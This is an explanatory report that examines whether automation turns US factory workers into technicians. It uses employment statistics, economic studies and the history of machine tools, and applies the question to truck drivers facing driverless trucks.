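# Whether automation turns workers into technicians: US factories and truck driving

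## What the claim says and the terms needed to test it

Automation means giving a machine work that a person used to do. In American factories, robots and computer-controlled machine tools took over much of the welding, cutting and assembly. A common claim is that the workers became the technicians who run and repair the machines, and that automation therefore changes work more than it removes it. Whether this is true matters to truck drivers because several companies are developing heavy trucks that travel US highways with nobody at the wheel.

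### The argument and who makes it

In the strongest version of the argument, a machine takes over a task, which is one activity within a job, and seldom everything a worker does. Firms then need people to set up, watch and fix the machine. The machine also lowers costs, so customers buy more and firms hire for the work that is left. Because firms adopt new equipment over decades, retirement and ordinary turnover absorb most of the job losses while employers train the people who stay.

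Jeff Seger's *Will autonomous vehicles take truck drivers' jobs?* (2026) makes nearly all of these points about trucking. Seger, a consultant to the North American Council for Freight Efficiency, uses the examples of steam, electricity and computers to predict a future with control-room staff and mechanics who understand laser sensors. He also cites a Department of Transportation study in which even fast adoption removes only 1.7% of the long-haul workforce a year. But Seger accepts that driving jobs will go, since the driver is a fleet's largest operating cost. The article includes estimates, from studies Seger does not name, that one to two million jobs could be lost between 2035 and 2045, against 280,000 to 500,000 new ones.

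Companies that build the trucks are more confident. Torc's *Potential Workforce Impacts of Autonomous Trucks* (2025) says automation will "augment and improve, not replace" the workforce, and lists remote assistants, technicians and inspectors among the new jobs. Torc's chief commercial officer, Andrew Culhane, argued in Transport Topics' *How Self-Driving Trucks Could Create New Jobs* that people overestimate how much retraining will be needed. The jobs discussed there were those of dispatchers and repair technicians, rather than drivers, and the work would stay close to what it is now.

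Uber, which invested heavily in self-driving trucks, made a different promise in 2018. In all nine scenarios it ran, according to Overdrive's *Uber, who's invested big in autonomous truck tech...*, work shifted from long-haul to local driving. Uber's case was for more driving, with little about technicians. Brookings' *Automated trucking's rapid rise overlooks the need for skilled labor* (2017) is closer to the factory story because it suggests there could be new inspectors and on-call repair crews. It relied on a Labor Department survey in which heavy-truck drivers scored 22 out of 100 for how automated their work was, below the average of 29.6 for all occupations. The score measures how automated the job already was, so it would have been much the same whether or not self-driving trucks were coming.

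Christopher Chidzik, principal economist of the machine-tool trade association AMT, rejects the idea that robots are replacing people in factories. Chidzik's *Hit or Myth* (AMT, 2024) reports that job openings were 73.5% higher in 2024 than in the decade after the financial crisis, and attributes unfilled posts to an ageing population, the industry's poor image and a shortage of skills. Chidzik does not claim that production workers (the people who make and assemble the goods) became technicians. If the vacancies require skills that available workers lack, that is a reason to doubt that this change happened.

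Sceptics differ on whether automation threatens the number of jobs or their quality. Steve Viscelli, a sociologist at the University of Pennsylvania, estimated in the report *Driverless?* that autonomous trucks could replace up to 294,000 long-distance drivers. According to Working Partnerships USA's summary of the report, Viscelli thought the industry might still create more jobs than it lost, but worried about the pay and conditions of the new ones. The California Teamsters, a union that represents truck drivers, fear outright job losses, and in August 2026 they sued the state over its new rules for self-driving trucks. *The California Teamsters union is suing the state over self-driving trucks* (Bonk, 2026) gives the union's estimate as around 400,000 jobs, while the headline of Carscoops' *Teamsters Sue California Claiming Driverless Semis Threaten 200,000 Jobs* (2026) gives 200,000.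 The higher figure cannot be a count of Californian long-haul drivers, since Torc puts the number in the whole country at about 400,000.

David Autor, David Mindell and Elisabeth Reynolds, who study work and technology, take a middle position. In a book extract published as Engadget's *Hitting the Books*, they wrote that fears of a rapid end to driving jobs "are not supported", but they still expected automated driving systems to spread.

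### Three claims in one

Much of this disagreement comes from treating three claims as one. The composition claim is that technical jobs become a larger share of the work. The number claim is that there are enough new technical jobs to replace the jobs lost. The persons claim is that the people who held the old jobs get the new ones.

They can easily differ. For example, a hypothetical factory employs 90 production workers and 10 technicians, then buys robots that do the work of 50 production workers.

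| | Production workers | Technicians | All workers | Technicians' share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the robots | 90 | 10 | 100 | 10% |
| After, with no technicians hired | 40 | 10 | 50 | 20% |
| After, with 5 technicians hired | 40 | 15 | 55 | 27% |
| After, with 50 technicians hired | 40 | 60 | 100 | 60% |

If the factory hires nobody, the technical share of its workforce still doubles, so the composition claim is true, but only because so many other people have left. Hiring five technicians raises the share to 27% and leaves the plant with 45 fewer jobs than before. If four of the five come from a community college and one is a former welder from the shop floor, one of the fifty displaced workers has become a technician. Hiring fifty technicians would make the number claim hold exactly, but the persons claim would still fail if the plant recruited all of them from outside.

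A fair test of the number claim must cover more than a single plant. It must also count the new work at the firms that build, install and service the robots, and any technical jobs that displaced workers find with other employers.

The doubling in the invented factory has real counterparts. In *The Changing Nature of Work* (1999), the National Research Council described how office automation in banking and insurance cut the number of lower-level clerks, so the people who programmed and maintained the computers made up a larger share of the workforce. The council also described how automation can create technical jobs at the expense of the shop floor. Machines take over the routine part of a craft job, and the firm gives the harder part to planners, estimators or programmers, whose new technical work relies on skill that used to belong to the craft worker.

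National statistics can lead to the same mistake. Stephen Barley's *What Do Technicians Do?* (1993) reports that the number of professional and technical workers in the United States grew by 282% between 1950 and 1988, while the labour force grew by 94%. Their share of the labour force roughly doubled. But the official categories behind such figures include lawyers, nurses, clergy and actors, and the National Research Council attributed the growth to corporate expansion, commercial science and an ageing population as well as to new technology, so very little of it is evidence about welders.

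### From tasks to employment

A job is a bundle of tasks. Economists use "displacement" to mean that a machine has taken over one of those tasks, whether or not the worker loses the job. If ten workers each spend three-tenths of their time on a task that a machine takes over, the employer can use the same technology and either keep all ten, giving them other work, or regroup the remaining tasks into seven full jobs.

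Karen Levy's draft book chapter *RoboTruckers* (2021) uses bank tellers as its hopeful example. Cash machines took over much of the cash handling, yet in the 1990s and 2000s the number of tellers grew faster than the labour force, as tellers moved towards marketing and customer relations. Levy's counterexamples are lift operators and the boys who reset bowling pins, because both jobs involved little besides the task that machines took over.

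It is hard to predict which tasks automation will eliminate. Levy recalls an influential 2003 model by Autor, Frank Levy and Richard Murnane that separated routine tasks, which follow fixed steps, from non-routine ones. They classed truck driving as non-routine and thought it was safe from automation by computers.

The standard way to add all this up comes from the economists Daron Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019), in *Automation and New Tasks*. In their framework, making anything requires a range of tasks, and firms assign each task to labour or to capital. Automation then affects the demand for labour in three ways:

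- The displacement effect: capital takes tasks from labour, and workers' share of the value produced falls.
- The productivity effect: production becomes cheaper, output grows, and firms want more labour for the tasks that people still do, in the same industry or elsewhere.
- The reinstatement effect: new tasks appear in which people have the advantage over machines, and labour's share rises again. Robot maintenance is an example.

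These effects need not balance. A machine only slightly cheaper than the worker displaces just as much labour as a far cheaper one, but brings a much smaller productivity gain that might offset the loss. Acemoglu and Restrepo attributed the slower growth of US employment over the three decades before 2019 to faster displacement, especially in manufacturing, together with weaker reinstatement and slower productivity growth. This is evidence against the number claim, at least for that period. It does not settle the persons claim, because the framework describes the demand for labour, not the careers of individual workers.

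For a single industry a simpler piece of arithmetic is often enough:

employment = output × labour per unit of output

By definition, employment equals output multiplied by labour per unit. Displacement lowers labour per unit, new tasks raise it, and the productivity effect raises output. If the invented factory made 1,000 units a day with 100 workers, it used 0.1 of a worker per unit. With 55 workers and the same output, it uses 0.055, and it would have to sell about 1,820 units a day, 82% more, to employ 100 people again.

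Employment has grown in some industries after mechanisation and shrunk in others. David Henderson, in a 2018 article for Econlib, gave the example of English cotton, where the number of spinners and weavers rose from 7,900 in 1760 to 320,000 by 1796, after Richard Arkwright's spinning machinery had made cloth cheap. In American farming, the number of workers fell from 11.3 million in 1900 to 2.9 million in 2000, although the labour force as a whole grew fivefold.

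The difference is how buyers respond to price. If the price falls in step with the labour in each unit, employment grows only when a 1% price cut raises sales by more than 1%. Labour is usually only part of the cost, so the price falls by less than the labour does, and buyers must respond even more strongly for employment to grow. Henderson cited a simulation based on Uber's work in which a million driverless long-distance trucks create a need for 1.4 million more local drivers. A result like that depends on demand for freight rising strongly as its price falls, as demand for cotton did.

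### Who counts as a technician

Official job categories are a poor guide to who is a technician. In the 1990s the Bureau of Labor Statistics placed pilots, paralegals and dental hygienists among technicians and related occupations, but put the mechanics who repair factory machinery in a different category. Barley's *Technicians in the Workplace* (1996) instead goes by what people did at work, drawing on ethnographies, studies in which researchers watch people on the job over long periods.

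In Barley's analysis, all technicians work between physical things and the information that other people use about them. They do two kinds of work. The first is transformation. In an automated plant, for example, a technician turns the state of the machinery into readings that engineers and managers can act on. The second is caretaking, which means keeping the machinery in good order, often with the help of those readings. Some technicians act as a buffer, sparing professionals direct contact with the equipment or material. Others are brokers who connect their employer with the wider technical community around a machine.

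Technicians need to understand the principles behind their equipment, which they can learn in a classroom. They also need a feel for particular machines, down to small sounds and vibrations that a novice would miss, and this comes from practice. An experienced machine operator can build on that feel but also needs to know the principles. In *The New Crafts*, Gapper (1992) put technicians' formal education at no more than a two-year associate's degree, followed by continuing training.

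A technician is a worker who sets up, monitors, diagnoses or repairs technical equipment, usually with training short of an engineering degree. Someone who loads parts into a robot and presses start is a production worker, whatever the job title. Of the four kinds of operating job that Seger expects in trucking, the control-room specialist and the mechanic are technicians, the local driver is not, and the yard worker who couples trailers and inspects trucks is a doubtful case.

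### Truck drivers and driverless trucks

Truck driving includes several occupations. Long-haul drivers cover long distances, mostly on highways, and may sleep in the cab for several nights in a row. Short-haul drivers make local or regional trips. Studies often use 150 miles as the cutoff between the two.

The freight business also divides the work by shipment size. In full truckload, one customer's goods fill the trailer and a driver takes them straight from origin to destination. Less-than-truckload carriers combine shipments from several customers, so local drivers collect the freight, other drivers haul it between terminals, and local drivers deliver it. Parcel companies run a similar network for small packages. An owner-operator is a driver who owns or leases the truck and works as an independent business. Owner-operators can work in any of these trades but are most familiar in full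 truckload.

These differences affect how much workers lose when their jobs disappear. Of the 294,000 jobs Viscelli counted as at risk, 83,000 were among the best in the industry, with stable careers and average earnings of $60,000 to $70,000 a year, as Robotics 24/7 reported in *Driverless Trucks Could Potentially Replace Many of the Nation's Best Long-Distance Trucking Jobs*. The other 211,000 paid an average of $46,000 to $53,000.

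Any percentage also depends on who is counted as a truck driver. Torc counts 3.3 million truck drivers, about 12% of them long-haul. Brookings counted nearly 1.5 million workers in the trucking industry, about 60% of them drivers, or some 900,000. Much of the gap arises because many drivers work for retailers, builders and other firms outside the trucking industry.

The term "self-driving" is just as loose. SAE, the engineering body that sets car industry standards, grades automation from Level 0 to Level 5. At Level 2 the vehicle can steer and brake, but a person must watch the road. At Level 3 the system monitors the road and prompts the person to take over when it reaches its limits. At Level 4 the vehicle can drive without that person, but only in certain conditions, and at Level 5 it can do so without those restrictions.

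For the question of jobs, a driverless truck is a Level 4 truck that drives itself on approved routes and in approved conditions, with nobody on board responsible for driving. Staff in a control centre may still advise it. A truck with a safety driver does not qualify, however rarely that person touches the wheel, because the company still pays someone to be there. The best-known early demonstration, a 120-mile beer delivery across Colorado in 2016, was not driverless by this definition. Levy notes that it had a safety driver and an escort of four patrol cars, three company vehicles and two tow trucks.

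The test also distinguishes permission to experiment from a working service. *California's first self-driving trucks are already testing* (Popa, 2026) reports that California issued its first permits to test autonomous trucks in August 2026, to the developers Aurora and Kodiak, days after the Teamsters sued. According to Heavy Duty Trucking's *Kodiak: Driverless Long-Haul Truck Launch on Track for 2026*, Kodiak still expected in September to start a commercial long-haul service without drivers by the end of the year, and put its safety case, the documented argument that the truck is safe enough to run, at 93% complete.

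## What happened to factory jobs in the United States

Official job counts can be used to test the composition and number claims. Testing the persons claim requires data that follow individual workers from one job to the next, which researchers in several European countries have used. Official counts record only how many people hold each kind of job on a given date.

### Employment and output since 1979

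US manufacturing employment peaked at 19.5 million in 1979, when factories provided a quarter of all private-sector jobs, according to economist Kyle Handley's *What happened to U.S. manufacturing?* (2024). The decline was slow at first, and factories still employed 17.1 million people at the start of this century (Congressional Research Service, *Job Creation in the Manufacturing Revival*, 2019). Factories then lost almost 6 million jobs between 2000 and 2010. Employment grew about 12% over the next twelve years, to nearly 13 million, and has slipped a little since.

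The United States had 12.6 million factory jobs in April 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Manufacturing* page. By November it had about 12.7 million. The November figure adds the gain of 117,000 since December 2025, given in the bureau's *The Employment Situation* (2026), to the December level of 12.58 million in its *All Employees, Manufacturing* series. Factory employment was then about 6.8 million jobs, or 35%, below its peak.

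Even the small recovery of 2026 is in doubt. The economist Menzie Chinn (2026) pointed out in *A Manufacturing Employment Recovery?* that payroll data from the company ADP are essentially flat, and that the official series shows very little recovery in blue-collar jobs. The Federal Reserve's annual revision also cut its estimate of growth in manufacturing production since January 2025 from 4% to 2.6% (Chinn, 2026, *Manufacturing Triumph Not So Triumphant*).

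Over the long run, though, factory output has clearly grown faster than employment. In Handley's data, inflation-adjusted value added per factory worker has risen almost continuously since 1947. The Congressional Research Service found that output rose 24% between the low point of June 2009 and mid-2019, while employment rose only 10%. Each unit of output therefore took about 11% less labour in mid-2019 than in June 2009.

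Steel is the most extreme case. In 2018, about 82,800 people made 14% more steel than nearly 399,000 people had made in 1980, so output per worker was about 5.5 times as high. American mills would have had to sell about 5.5 times their 1980 tonnage to keep all 399,000 people employed at 2018 productivity.

### How the mix of jobs changed

The consultancy Deloitte found that production jobs in US manufacturing fell by an average of 2% a year from 1999 to 2018, roughly the same rate as all manufacturing jobs. Its figures come from a Bureau of Labor Statistics survey that asks employers how many people they have in each occupation. Production workers still held 51.3% of factory jobs in 2018, or 6.4 million. A 2% annual decline implies that they held about 9.4 million in 1999, so roughly 3 million production jobs were lost over the two decades, while production workers' share of factory jobs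 hardly changed.

The production share held up, but it should have dropped a long way if machines had replaced production workers and technicians had taken their place. One reason it held up is that office jobs shrank even faster, at 2.8% a year, and their share fell from 10.6% to 8.9%.

The table below shows technical jobs in more detail, using the Bureau's *National Industry-Specific Occupational Employment and Wage Estimates* for May 2007 and May 2011. The official engineering category combines graduate engineers with engineering technicians, so the table separates them by adding up the individual technician occupations.

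| Jobs within manufacturing | May 2007 | May 2011 | Change | Share in 2007 | Share in 2011 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Production | 7,339,760 | 5,907,010 | −1,432,750 | 52.6% | 50.9% |
| Installation, maintenance and repair | 690,310 | 576,040 | −114,270 | 4.9% | 5.0% |
| Engineering technicians | 175,620 | 157,880 | −17,740 | 1.3% | 1.4% |
| Engineers, drafters and related jobs | 627,660 | 576,300 | −51,360 | 4.5% | 5.0% |
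| Computer and mathematical | 270,190 | 276,140 | +5,950 | 1.9% | 2.4% |
| All occupations | 13,960,700 | 11,606,530 | −2,354,170 | 100% | 100% |

Maintenance workers and engineering technicians together rose from 6.2% of factory jobs in 2007 to 6.3% in 2011, so the composition claim is barely true for those four years. But the number of these technical jobs fell by 132,000. Their share rose only because other factory jobs disappeared slightly faster, as in the hypothetical factory that bought robots and hired no technicians.

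A few technical occupations grew. The number of factory programmers of computer-controlled machine tools rose by 2,580, from 16,360 in 2007 to 18,940 in 2011, while the number of people operating those machines fell by more than 11,000. The Bureau classifies both as production jobs, so the table counts neither as technical.

The years 2007 to 2011 include a severe recession, so they are a poor period in which to look for new jobs of any kind. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *A look at manufacturing occupations for National Manufacturing Day* (2025) gives counts of the largest factory occupations for May 2024, which can be compared with the earlier tables.

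| Occupation within manufacturing | May 2007 | May 2011 | May 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial machinery mechanics | 166,420 | 163,640 | 223,700 |
| General maintenance and repair workers | 254,550 | 196,390 | 206,550 |
| Industrial engineers | 144,980 | 147,370 | 237,030 |
| Machinists | 328,270 | 294,620 | 249,790 |
| Welders, cutters, solderers and brazers | 258,650 | 206,250 | 278,780 |

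Industrial machinery mechanics, who repair production equipment, are the occupation in the statistics closest to the robot technician of the popular story. Their number held almost steady through the slump, when production jobs were disappearing fastest. It then grew by more than a third, but in years when factories were also hiring production workers again. There were about half a million more production jobs in 2024 than in 2011, and more welders than before the recession, although welding is the textbook example of work that robots do.

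Production jobs' share of manufacturing employment has barely changed since 2018. It was still about half in 2024, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Producing the goods of the future* (2026).

Other official figures look different because they measure different things, though writers sometimes quote them as if they were equivalent. In a household survey used by the Congressional Research Service, only two in five manufacturing workers had jobs directly making things in 2018, down nearly four percentage points since 2000, while 32% held management or professional jobs. In the monthly payroll figures for April 2026, 8.77 million of the 12.6 million people in manufacturing, or 70%, were "production and nonsupervisory" employees. That category includes maintenance and repair staff, so an assembler who retrained to fix robots would stay in it.

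Some production jobs have also moved out of the manufacturing statistics without leaving the factory. Government counts treat temporary workers as employees of the agency that supplies them. In 2018, employment agencies employed 23% of team assemblers, who do general assembly-line work. These agency assemblers earned a median wage of $12.36 an hour, 23% less than assemblers employed directly by manufacturers. *Upskilling and Downsizing in American Manufacturing* (Carnevale, Ridley and colleagues, 2019) cites an estimate that outsourcing to other American firms explains as much as 21% of the fall in manufacturing employment between 1987 and 2002. Factory work has therefore declined somewhat less than the official job counts suggest. Those counts also exclude maintenance contractors, so they may miss some technicians.

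### Technical jobs gained for each production job lost

Manufacturing had about 6.4 million production jobs in 2024 (half of 12.8 million), roughly 900,000 fewer than in 2007. It had 57,280 more industrial machinery mechanics, or about six for every hundred production jobs lost. The ratio was higher, at ten per hundred, in the invented factory that hired five technicians after cutting fifty production jobs.

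Six mechanic jobs gained for every hundred production jobs lost is a generous figure, because factories employed 48,000 fewer general maintenance workers in 2024 than in 2007. Some of the growth in mechanics may be the same repair work under a more specialised title. Together, the two occupations gained 9,280 jobs, or one for every hundred production jobs lost. Adding the 92,050 extra industrial engineers would raise the ratio to about eleven per hundred, but most industrial engineers have a bachelor's degree and are not technicians in the sense used here.

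The number of industrial machinery mechanics reportedly rose from 213,000 in 2002 to 393,000 in 2022, a gain of 180,000. These cannot be factory figures, since the Bureau found only 223,700 such mechanics in manufacturing in 2024. They almost certainly cover all industries, including power plants, warehouses and repair contractors, so the gap between 393,000 and 223,700 does not reflect a fall in employment.

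The wider count is still useful because it includes technicians who work for service firms. If all 180,000 extra mechanics owed their jobs to factory automation, that would again be six jobs gained for every hundred of the roughly 3 million production jobs lost between 1999 and 2018. The periods do not match exactly, and the figure leaves out the engineers and software developers who design automated equipment. But those uncounted jobs would have to number in the millions to close the gap.

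Workers' education also suggests that factories did not hire technicians in large numbers. Such hiring should have increased the number of manufacturing workers with an associate's degree in an occupational subject, but the Congressional Research Service found that this number fell by 67,000 between 2000 and 2018. Over the same period, the number with graduate degrees rose by about 357,000.

The service sector added 23 million jobs between 2000 and 2022, by Handley's count, including 9 million in healthcare and almost 6 million in professional and business services. That is far more than the number of factory jobs lost. It supports the broader economic argument that new work appears somewhere, but the new healthcare jobs are not evidence that automation turns welders into robot technicians.

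The forecasts are better for technicians, at least in percentage terms. The Bureau expects manufacturing to add 41,200 industrial machinery mechanics between 2024 and 2034, more than any other occupation in the sector, because automated machinery needs maintenance. That is growth of about 18%, but only about 4,100 jobs a year in a sector of 12.8 million, whose total the Bureau expects to change little. By comparison, it projects nearly a million openings a year in production occupations across all industries, mostly to replace people who retire or move to other work.

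In a 2026 forecast, Deloitte and The Manufacturing Institute, a workforce body linked to the manufacturers' trade association, estimated that technician jobs in manufacturing could grow six times faster than production jobs between 2025 and 2030. They took each occupation's average growth rate from 2010 to 2025 and extended it for another five years. But factory employment was at its low point in 2010, so they assumed that growth rates from a recovery would continue.

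Technical jobs could grow six times faster than production jobs and still add fewer jobs if there are fewer of them to begin with. Growth of 1% in 6.4 million production jobs would add 64,000, while growth of 6% in a technical workforce of 500,000 would add 30,000. Deloitte describes technicians as a relatively small share of a manufacturer's staff. The same forecast includes 2.3 million technician openings by 2030, but these are spread across all industries and include the replacement of people who leave.

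A stronger objection is that the ratio counts all lost production jobs, including the many that were lost for reasons other than automation, above all imports. When imports close a textile mill, they don't create jobs for robot technicians. If automation caused only a third of the losses, the ratio would rise from six per hundred to eighteen.

### Automation or trade

The Congressional Research Service describes three industries that lost jobs for different reasons. Clothing manufacturers employed 1.3 million Americans in 1980 and 108,000 by 2019. Sewing has proved hard to automate, and the jobs disappeared because imports from low-wage countries replaced American production. Steelmakers came to produce more steel with a fifth as many workers. Paper output settled about 20% below its level in the late 1990s because people used less paper, and employment in the industry fell by 40%.

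For manufacturing as a whole the causes are much harder to separate. The best-known attempt to measure automation's part is Acemoglu and Restrepo's *Robots and Jobs* (2020). They divided the country into 722 commuting zones, areas within which most people both live and work, and compared changes in employment and wages between 1990 and 2007. A zone's exposure to robots depended on which industries it had to begin with:

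exposure = the sum, over all industries, of (the industry's share of local jobs × the growth of robots per worker in that industry)

A town full of car plants therefore scored high, and a town of hospitals and offices scored low. American firms might buy robots because of local conditions, such as a shortage of workers, which would confuse cause and effect. To avoid this, Acemoglu and Restrepo used robot growth in the same industries in several European countries, which conditions in Ohio or Michigan could not influence.

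"Robots and Jobs: Evidence from US Labor Markets" found that one more robot per thousand workers lowered the share of the population in work by 0.2 percentage points and wages by 0.42%. The robots added between 1990 and 2007 reduced employment by about 400,000 jobs. These estimates include new local work such as robot maintenance, which did not make up for the losses, since employment fell in areas more exposed to robots relative to other areas.

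Critics point out that a comparison between zones shows only that some places did worse than others. Acemoglu and Restrepo's national total therefore depends on how they modeled the benefit of cheaper goods from robot-using areas to the rest of the country. Critics also note that car plants used a large share of all industrial robots, so the most exposed places were often car towns that had other troubles in those years. Acemoglu and Restrepo tested for this and still found negative effects.

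Lawrence Mishel and Josh Bivens of the Economic Policy Institute, responding to an earlier version of the study, objected to treating robots as a stand-in for automation in general. They also pointed out that the estimated job losses were small compared with those from trade with China. Manufacturing employment fell by about 4 million between 1990 and 2007, so even if every job lost to robots had been in a factory, robots would explain only a tenth of the fall. Computer-controlled machine tools and other older forms of automation may have eliminated more jobs, but this study does not measure their effects.

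The main research on China used much the same design. In *The China Syndrome* (2013), David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson compared commuting zones whose industries faced different amounts of competition from Chinese imports. Zones facing more competition lost more factory jobs and had more people claiming unemployment and other benefits. They estimated that Chinese imports accounted for about a quarter of the decline in manufacturing employment between 1990 and 2007. The timing also fits, since imports from China accelerated after the country joined the World Trade Organization in 2001, when factory employment began its steepest fall.

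Handley makes the same objection here that critics made about robots: differences between places do not show the national effect. He and several co-authors examined confidential records of individual firms and plants. About half of the jobs lost to Chinese competition disappeared when plants closed. But around 40% of the relative loss of factory jobs came from plants that stayed open and changed their main business from manufacturing to services such as design, research or wholesale trade. When a plant makes that change, all its workers are counted as leaving manufacturing at once. Handley and his co-authors found that gains in service jobs offset the factory losses, leaving total employment unchanged. However, the people who had worked on the production line may not have had the skills for the new jobs.

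Trade does not explain the whole decline either. Manufacturing's share of employment fell by between 30% and 65% in Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and the United States between 1980 and 2012. Manufacturing jobs in China fell from 151 million in 2013 to 129 million in 2019. The world total fell from 355 million to 324 million over the same period, and jobs moving from one country to another cannot account for that drop.

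Trade and technology often worked together. Handley describes how cheap communication let an engineer send a precise design to a supplier anywhere in the world, which made it easier to move production abroad. The share of American manufacturing plants that bought computers rose from about 10% in 1987 to more than 60% in 2002, and imports rose alongside the use of such technology. A job that moved to Shenzhen because of a computer-aided design file could reasonably be counted as lost to either trade or technology.

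Susan Houseman, an economist at the Upjohn Institute, has questioned the common argument that automation must be the main cause of factory job losses because American factories kept producing more with fewer workers. In *Understanding the Decline of U.S. Manufacturing Employment* (2018), she showed that most of the growth in measured output came from a single industry, computers and electronics. Statisticians adjust output for quality. If this year's computer costs the same as last year's but is much more powerful, they record a large rise in output even when the factory ships the same number of computers.

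The effect on the total can be large. If computers make up 10% of manufacturing output, and their quality-adjusted output grows fivefold while every other industry stands still, total output rises by 40%. Houseman found that American manufacturing output grew weakly when computers were excluded. Weak growth is what one would expect if imports were taking customers away, so the national totals cannot show whether automation or trade caused the job losses. The computer industry itself lost more than 700,000 jobs between 2000 and 2010.

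Steel is better evidence of rising productivity because a tonne of steel needs no such adjustment. But steel does not explain why rising productivity eliminates jobs in some periods and creates them in others.

### Why employment first rose with productivity

James Bessen, an economist at Boston University, studied that question in *Automation and Jobs* (2019), using long records of the American cotton textile, steel and car industries. In all three, productivity grew quickly for many decades, and employment grew with it for a long time before it started to fall. During the nineteenth century, machines took over 98% of the labour needed to weave a yard of cloth, yet the number of weavers increased.

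Bessen's explanation is that demand responds less to price cuts as a product becomes cheaper. In the early nineteenth century, cloth was expensive and most people owned few clothes. When the price fell, they bought much more, and demand grew faster than the labour needed per yard fell, so employment rose. By the middle of the twentieth century, most Americans had full wardrobes and cloth in their curtains and furniture. Further price cuts then increased sales only slightly, and each gain in productivity reduced the number of workers.

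Economists call the percentage rise in sales from a 1% price cut the price elasticity of demand. If the price again falls in step with labour per unit, then for small changes:

percentage change in employment ≈ (elasticity − 1) × percentage rise in productivity

The same machine can increase or reduce employment, depending on the price elasticity of demand. A 10% rise in productivity increases employment by about 5% if the elasticity is 1.5, but reduces employment by about 5% if the elasticity is 0.5.

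An invented example shows how the amount of work in an industry can rise and then fall while sales keep growing. Suppose the labour needed to make a yard of cloth falls from 8 hours to 4, then 2, then 1, while sales rise from 10 yards to 30, then 70, then 90. Total work rises from 80 hours to 120, then 140, then drops to 90. It drops in the last step because sales grow by less than a third while the labour per yard halves.

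This helps explain why the early history looks more optimistic than the recent figures. In the cotton industry of 1850 and the car industry of 1920, more machinery went with more jobs, most of them in production. American steel after 1980 was on the later part of the curve, and its output grew by 14% while its output per worker grew by about 450%. Employment in an automated industry therefore depends much more on how far its sales can still grow than on how many technicians its machines need.

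Bessen's account is a limited explanation of the American decline. It covers only three industries, and in all three, ordinary households gradually became able to afford the product for the first time. Foreign competition also makes the last part of each curve harder to interpret, because sales by American mills and car plants can level off when buyers turn to imports, even if demand for steel and cars has not fallen.

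## How automation changes the skills a factory job needs

A factory job can become more technical without changing its title. Someone who once guided a cutting tool by hand may now program the machine and diagnose its faults, yet still appear in official statistics as a production worker. If that happened widely, the claim that automation turns workers into technicians would be partly true, even though factories added few mechanics. But a machine can also take over the difficult part of a job and leave the worker to load parts.

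### The dispute over deskilling

In a 1958 *Harvard Business Review* article, James Bright of Harvard Business School asked whether automation raises skill requirements. He had studied 13 highly automated American plants. He ranked machinery on a 17-level scale, from bare hands and hand tools, through machines that repeat a fixed cycle, to machines that measure and correct their own work.

Operators needed more skill at first, when they moved from hand tools to powered machines that they had to set and guide. As the machinery became more automatic, they usually needed less, because it also did the guiding, measuring and correcting. A graph of operators' skill against the level of automation is therefore hump-shaped. The graph doesn't include the electricians and mechanics who maintain the machines, whose work may have become harder.

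Seymour Wolfbein (1962), who ran the US Labor Department's Office of Automation and Manpower, thought that automation in the 1950s had sped up the growth of skilled white-collar work and left less skilled workers with a disproportionate share of unemployment. He and Bright could both be right, because Wolfbein was describing the mix of jobs across the economy and Bright the demands of one kind of job.

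Harry Braverman, a former metalworker, wrote the best-known version of the pessimistic view, *Labor and Monopoly Capital* (1974). He argued that managers separate planning from production because workers who only follow instructions are cheaper and easier to control. On this view, growth in office and technical jobs does not show that skills are rising overall, because some of those jobs consist of thinking that production workers used to do.

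Bright and Braverman both expected operators to lose skill. Bright thought the loss depended on how much the machine could do, while Braverman thought it depended on what managers wanted. In Braverman's view, two plants with the same machine could therefore give its operators very different jobs.

### Who programs the machine tool

One way to test this is to look at machine tools, which cut metal into parts. On a manual lathe or milling machine, a machinist read the drawing, planned the order of the cuts and chose the cutting tool and its speed. The machinist then clamped the metal in place, guided the tool by hand and measured the result.

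Numerical control split this job up. A program specified where to cut, how deep, at what angle and how many times, and a controller moved the tool accordingly. A person still had to write the program, set up the machine and check the parts.

*How Does Information Technology Really Affect Productivity?* (Bartel, Ichniowski and Shaw, 2005) describes how the programming of machines changed at American valve makers. In the 1970s, computer programmers wrote the instructions away from the machine and put them on punched paper tape. The planning had moved from the machinist to the programmer, much as Braverman described. Later machines had the computer built into the controller. After 1998 some came with simpler "conversational" controls that operators could program themselves, and by 2003 these were standard on new machines.

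| | Who plans the cuts | What guides the tool | Operator's main work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual machine | Machinist | Machinist's hands | Planning, setting up, cutting, measuring |
| Tape-controlled machine | Programmer elsewhere | Program on tape | Setting up, loading, watching, measuring |
| Machine programmed at the controller | Often the operator | Program in the controller | Programming, setting up, checking |

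The historian David Noble argued in *Forces of Production* (1984) that the move to tape-controlled machines was partly a choice. Engineers in the 1940s had also developed "record-playback" machines, which recorded the movements as a machinist made the first part by hand and then repeated them, so the machinist still planned the work. Noble thought that managers preferred numerical control because it gave them more power over how the work was done and how fast. But numerical control could also cut aircraft parts too complicated for a machinist to guide a tool around easily.

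Plants still differed after programmable machines became common. *Productivity and Information Technology*, in *Management Science*, reports that plants used these machines most efficiently when production workers did more of the programming and each worker ran more machines. Unionised plants were also more efficient than others. If managers kept programming in the office only to control workers, they gave up some efficiency to do so.

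The kind of product probably also explains some of the difference. A plant that makes the same part for months needs few new programs, so one specialist can write them for many machines. But if products change every day, a plant loses time whenever an operator has to wait for a programmer.

Moving the programming to an office created few office jobs. In 2011, American factories had about one specialist programmer of these machines for every sixteen machinists.

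### Skill needs in American valve plants

Valves control the flow of liquids and gases through pipes, and plants make them mostly by cutting metal. Bartel, Ichniowski and Shaw chose the valve industry because its plants do similar work, which makes it easier to separate the effect of new machines from other differences between plants. They visited five plants and then arranged a telephone survey in 2002 and early 2003. It reached 212 plants, about half of the estimated 416 American valve makers with more than 20 employees.

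In the survey, each plant reported how long it took to make its main product in 1997 and in 2002. Bartel and colleagues compared the change at plants that had bought new equipment with the change at plants that had not. They also checked each stage of production separately. Automated inspection sensors shortened inspection but not machine setup. This suggests that the equipment itself made the difference, because better managers would probably have improved every stage.

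At a typical plant that had upgraded its machine tools, setting up a job took about three and a half hours instead of five. Cutting was also faster, and together these changes reduced the time for a typical batch of 150 valves from 55 hours to 43. Each machine usually needed one operator, so labour per batch fell by about 22%. The plant would have to make 28% more batches to give its operators the same hours as before.

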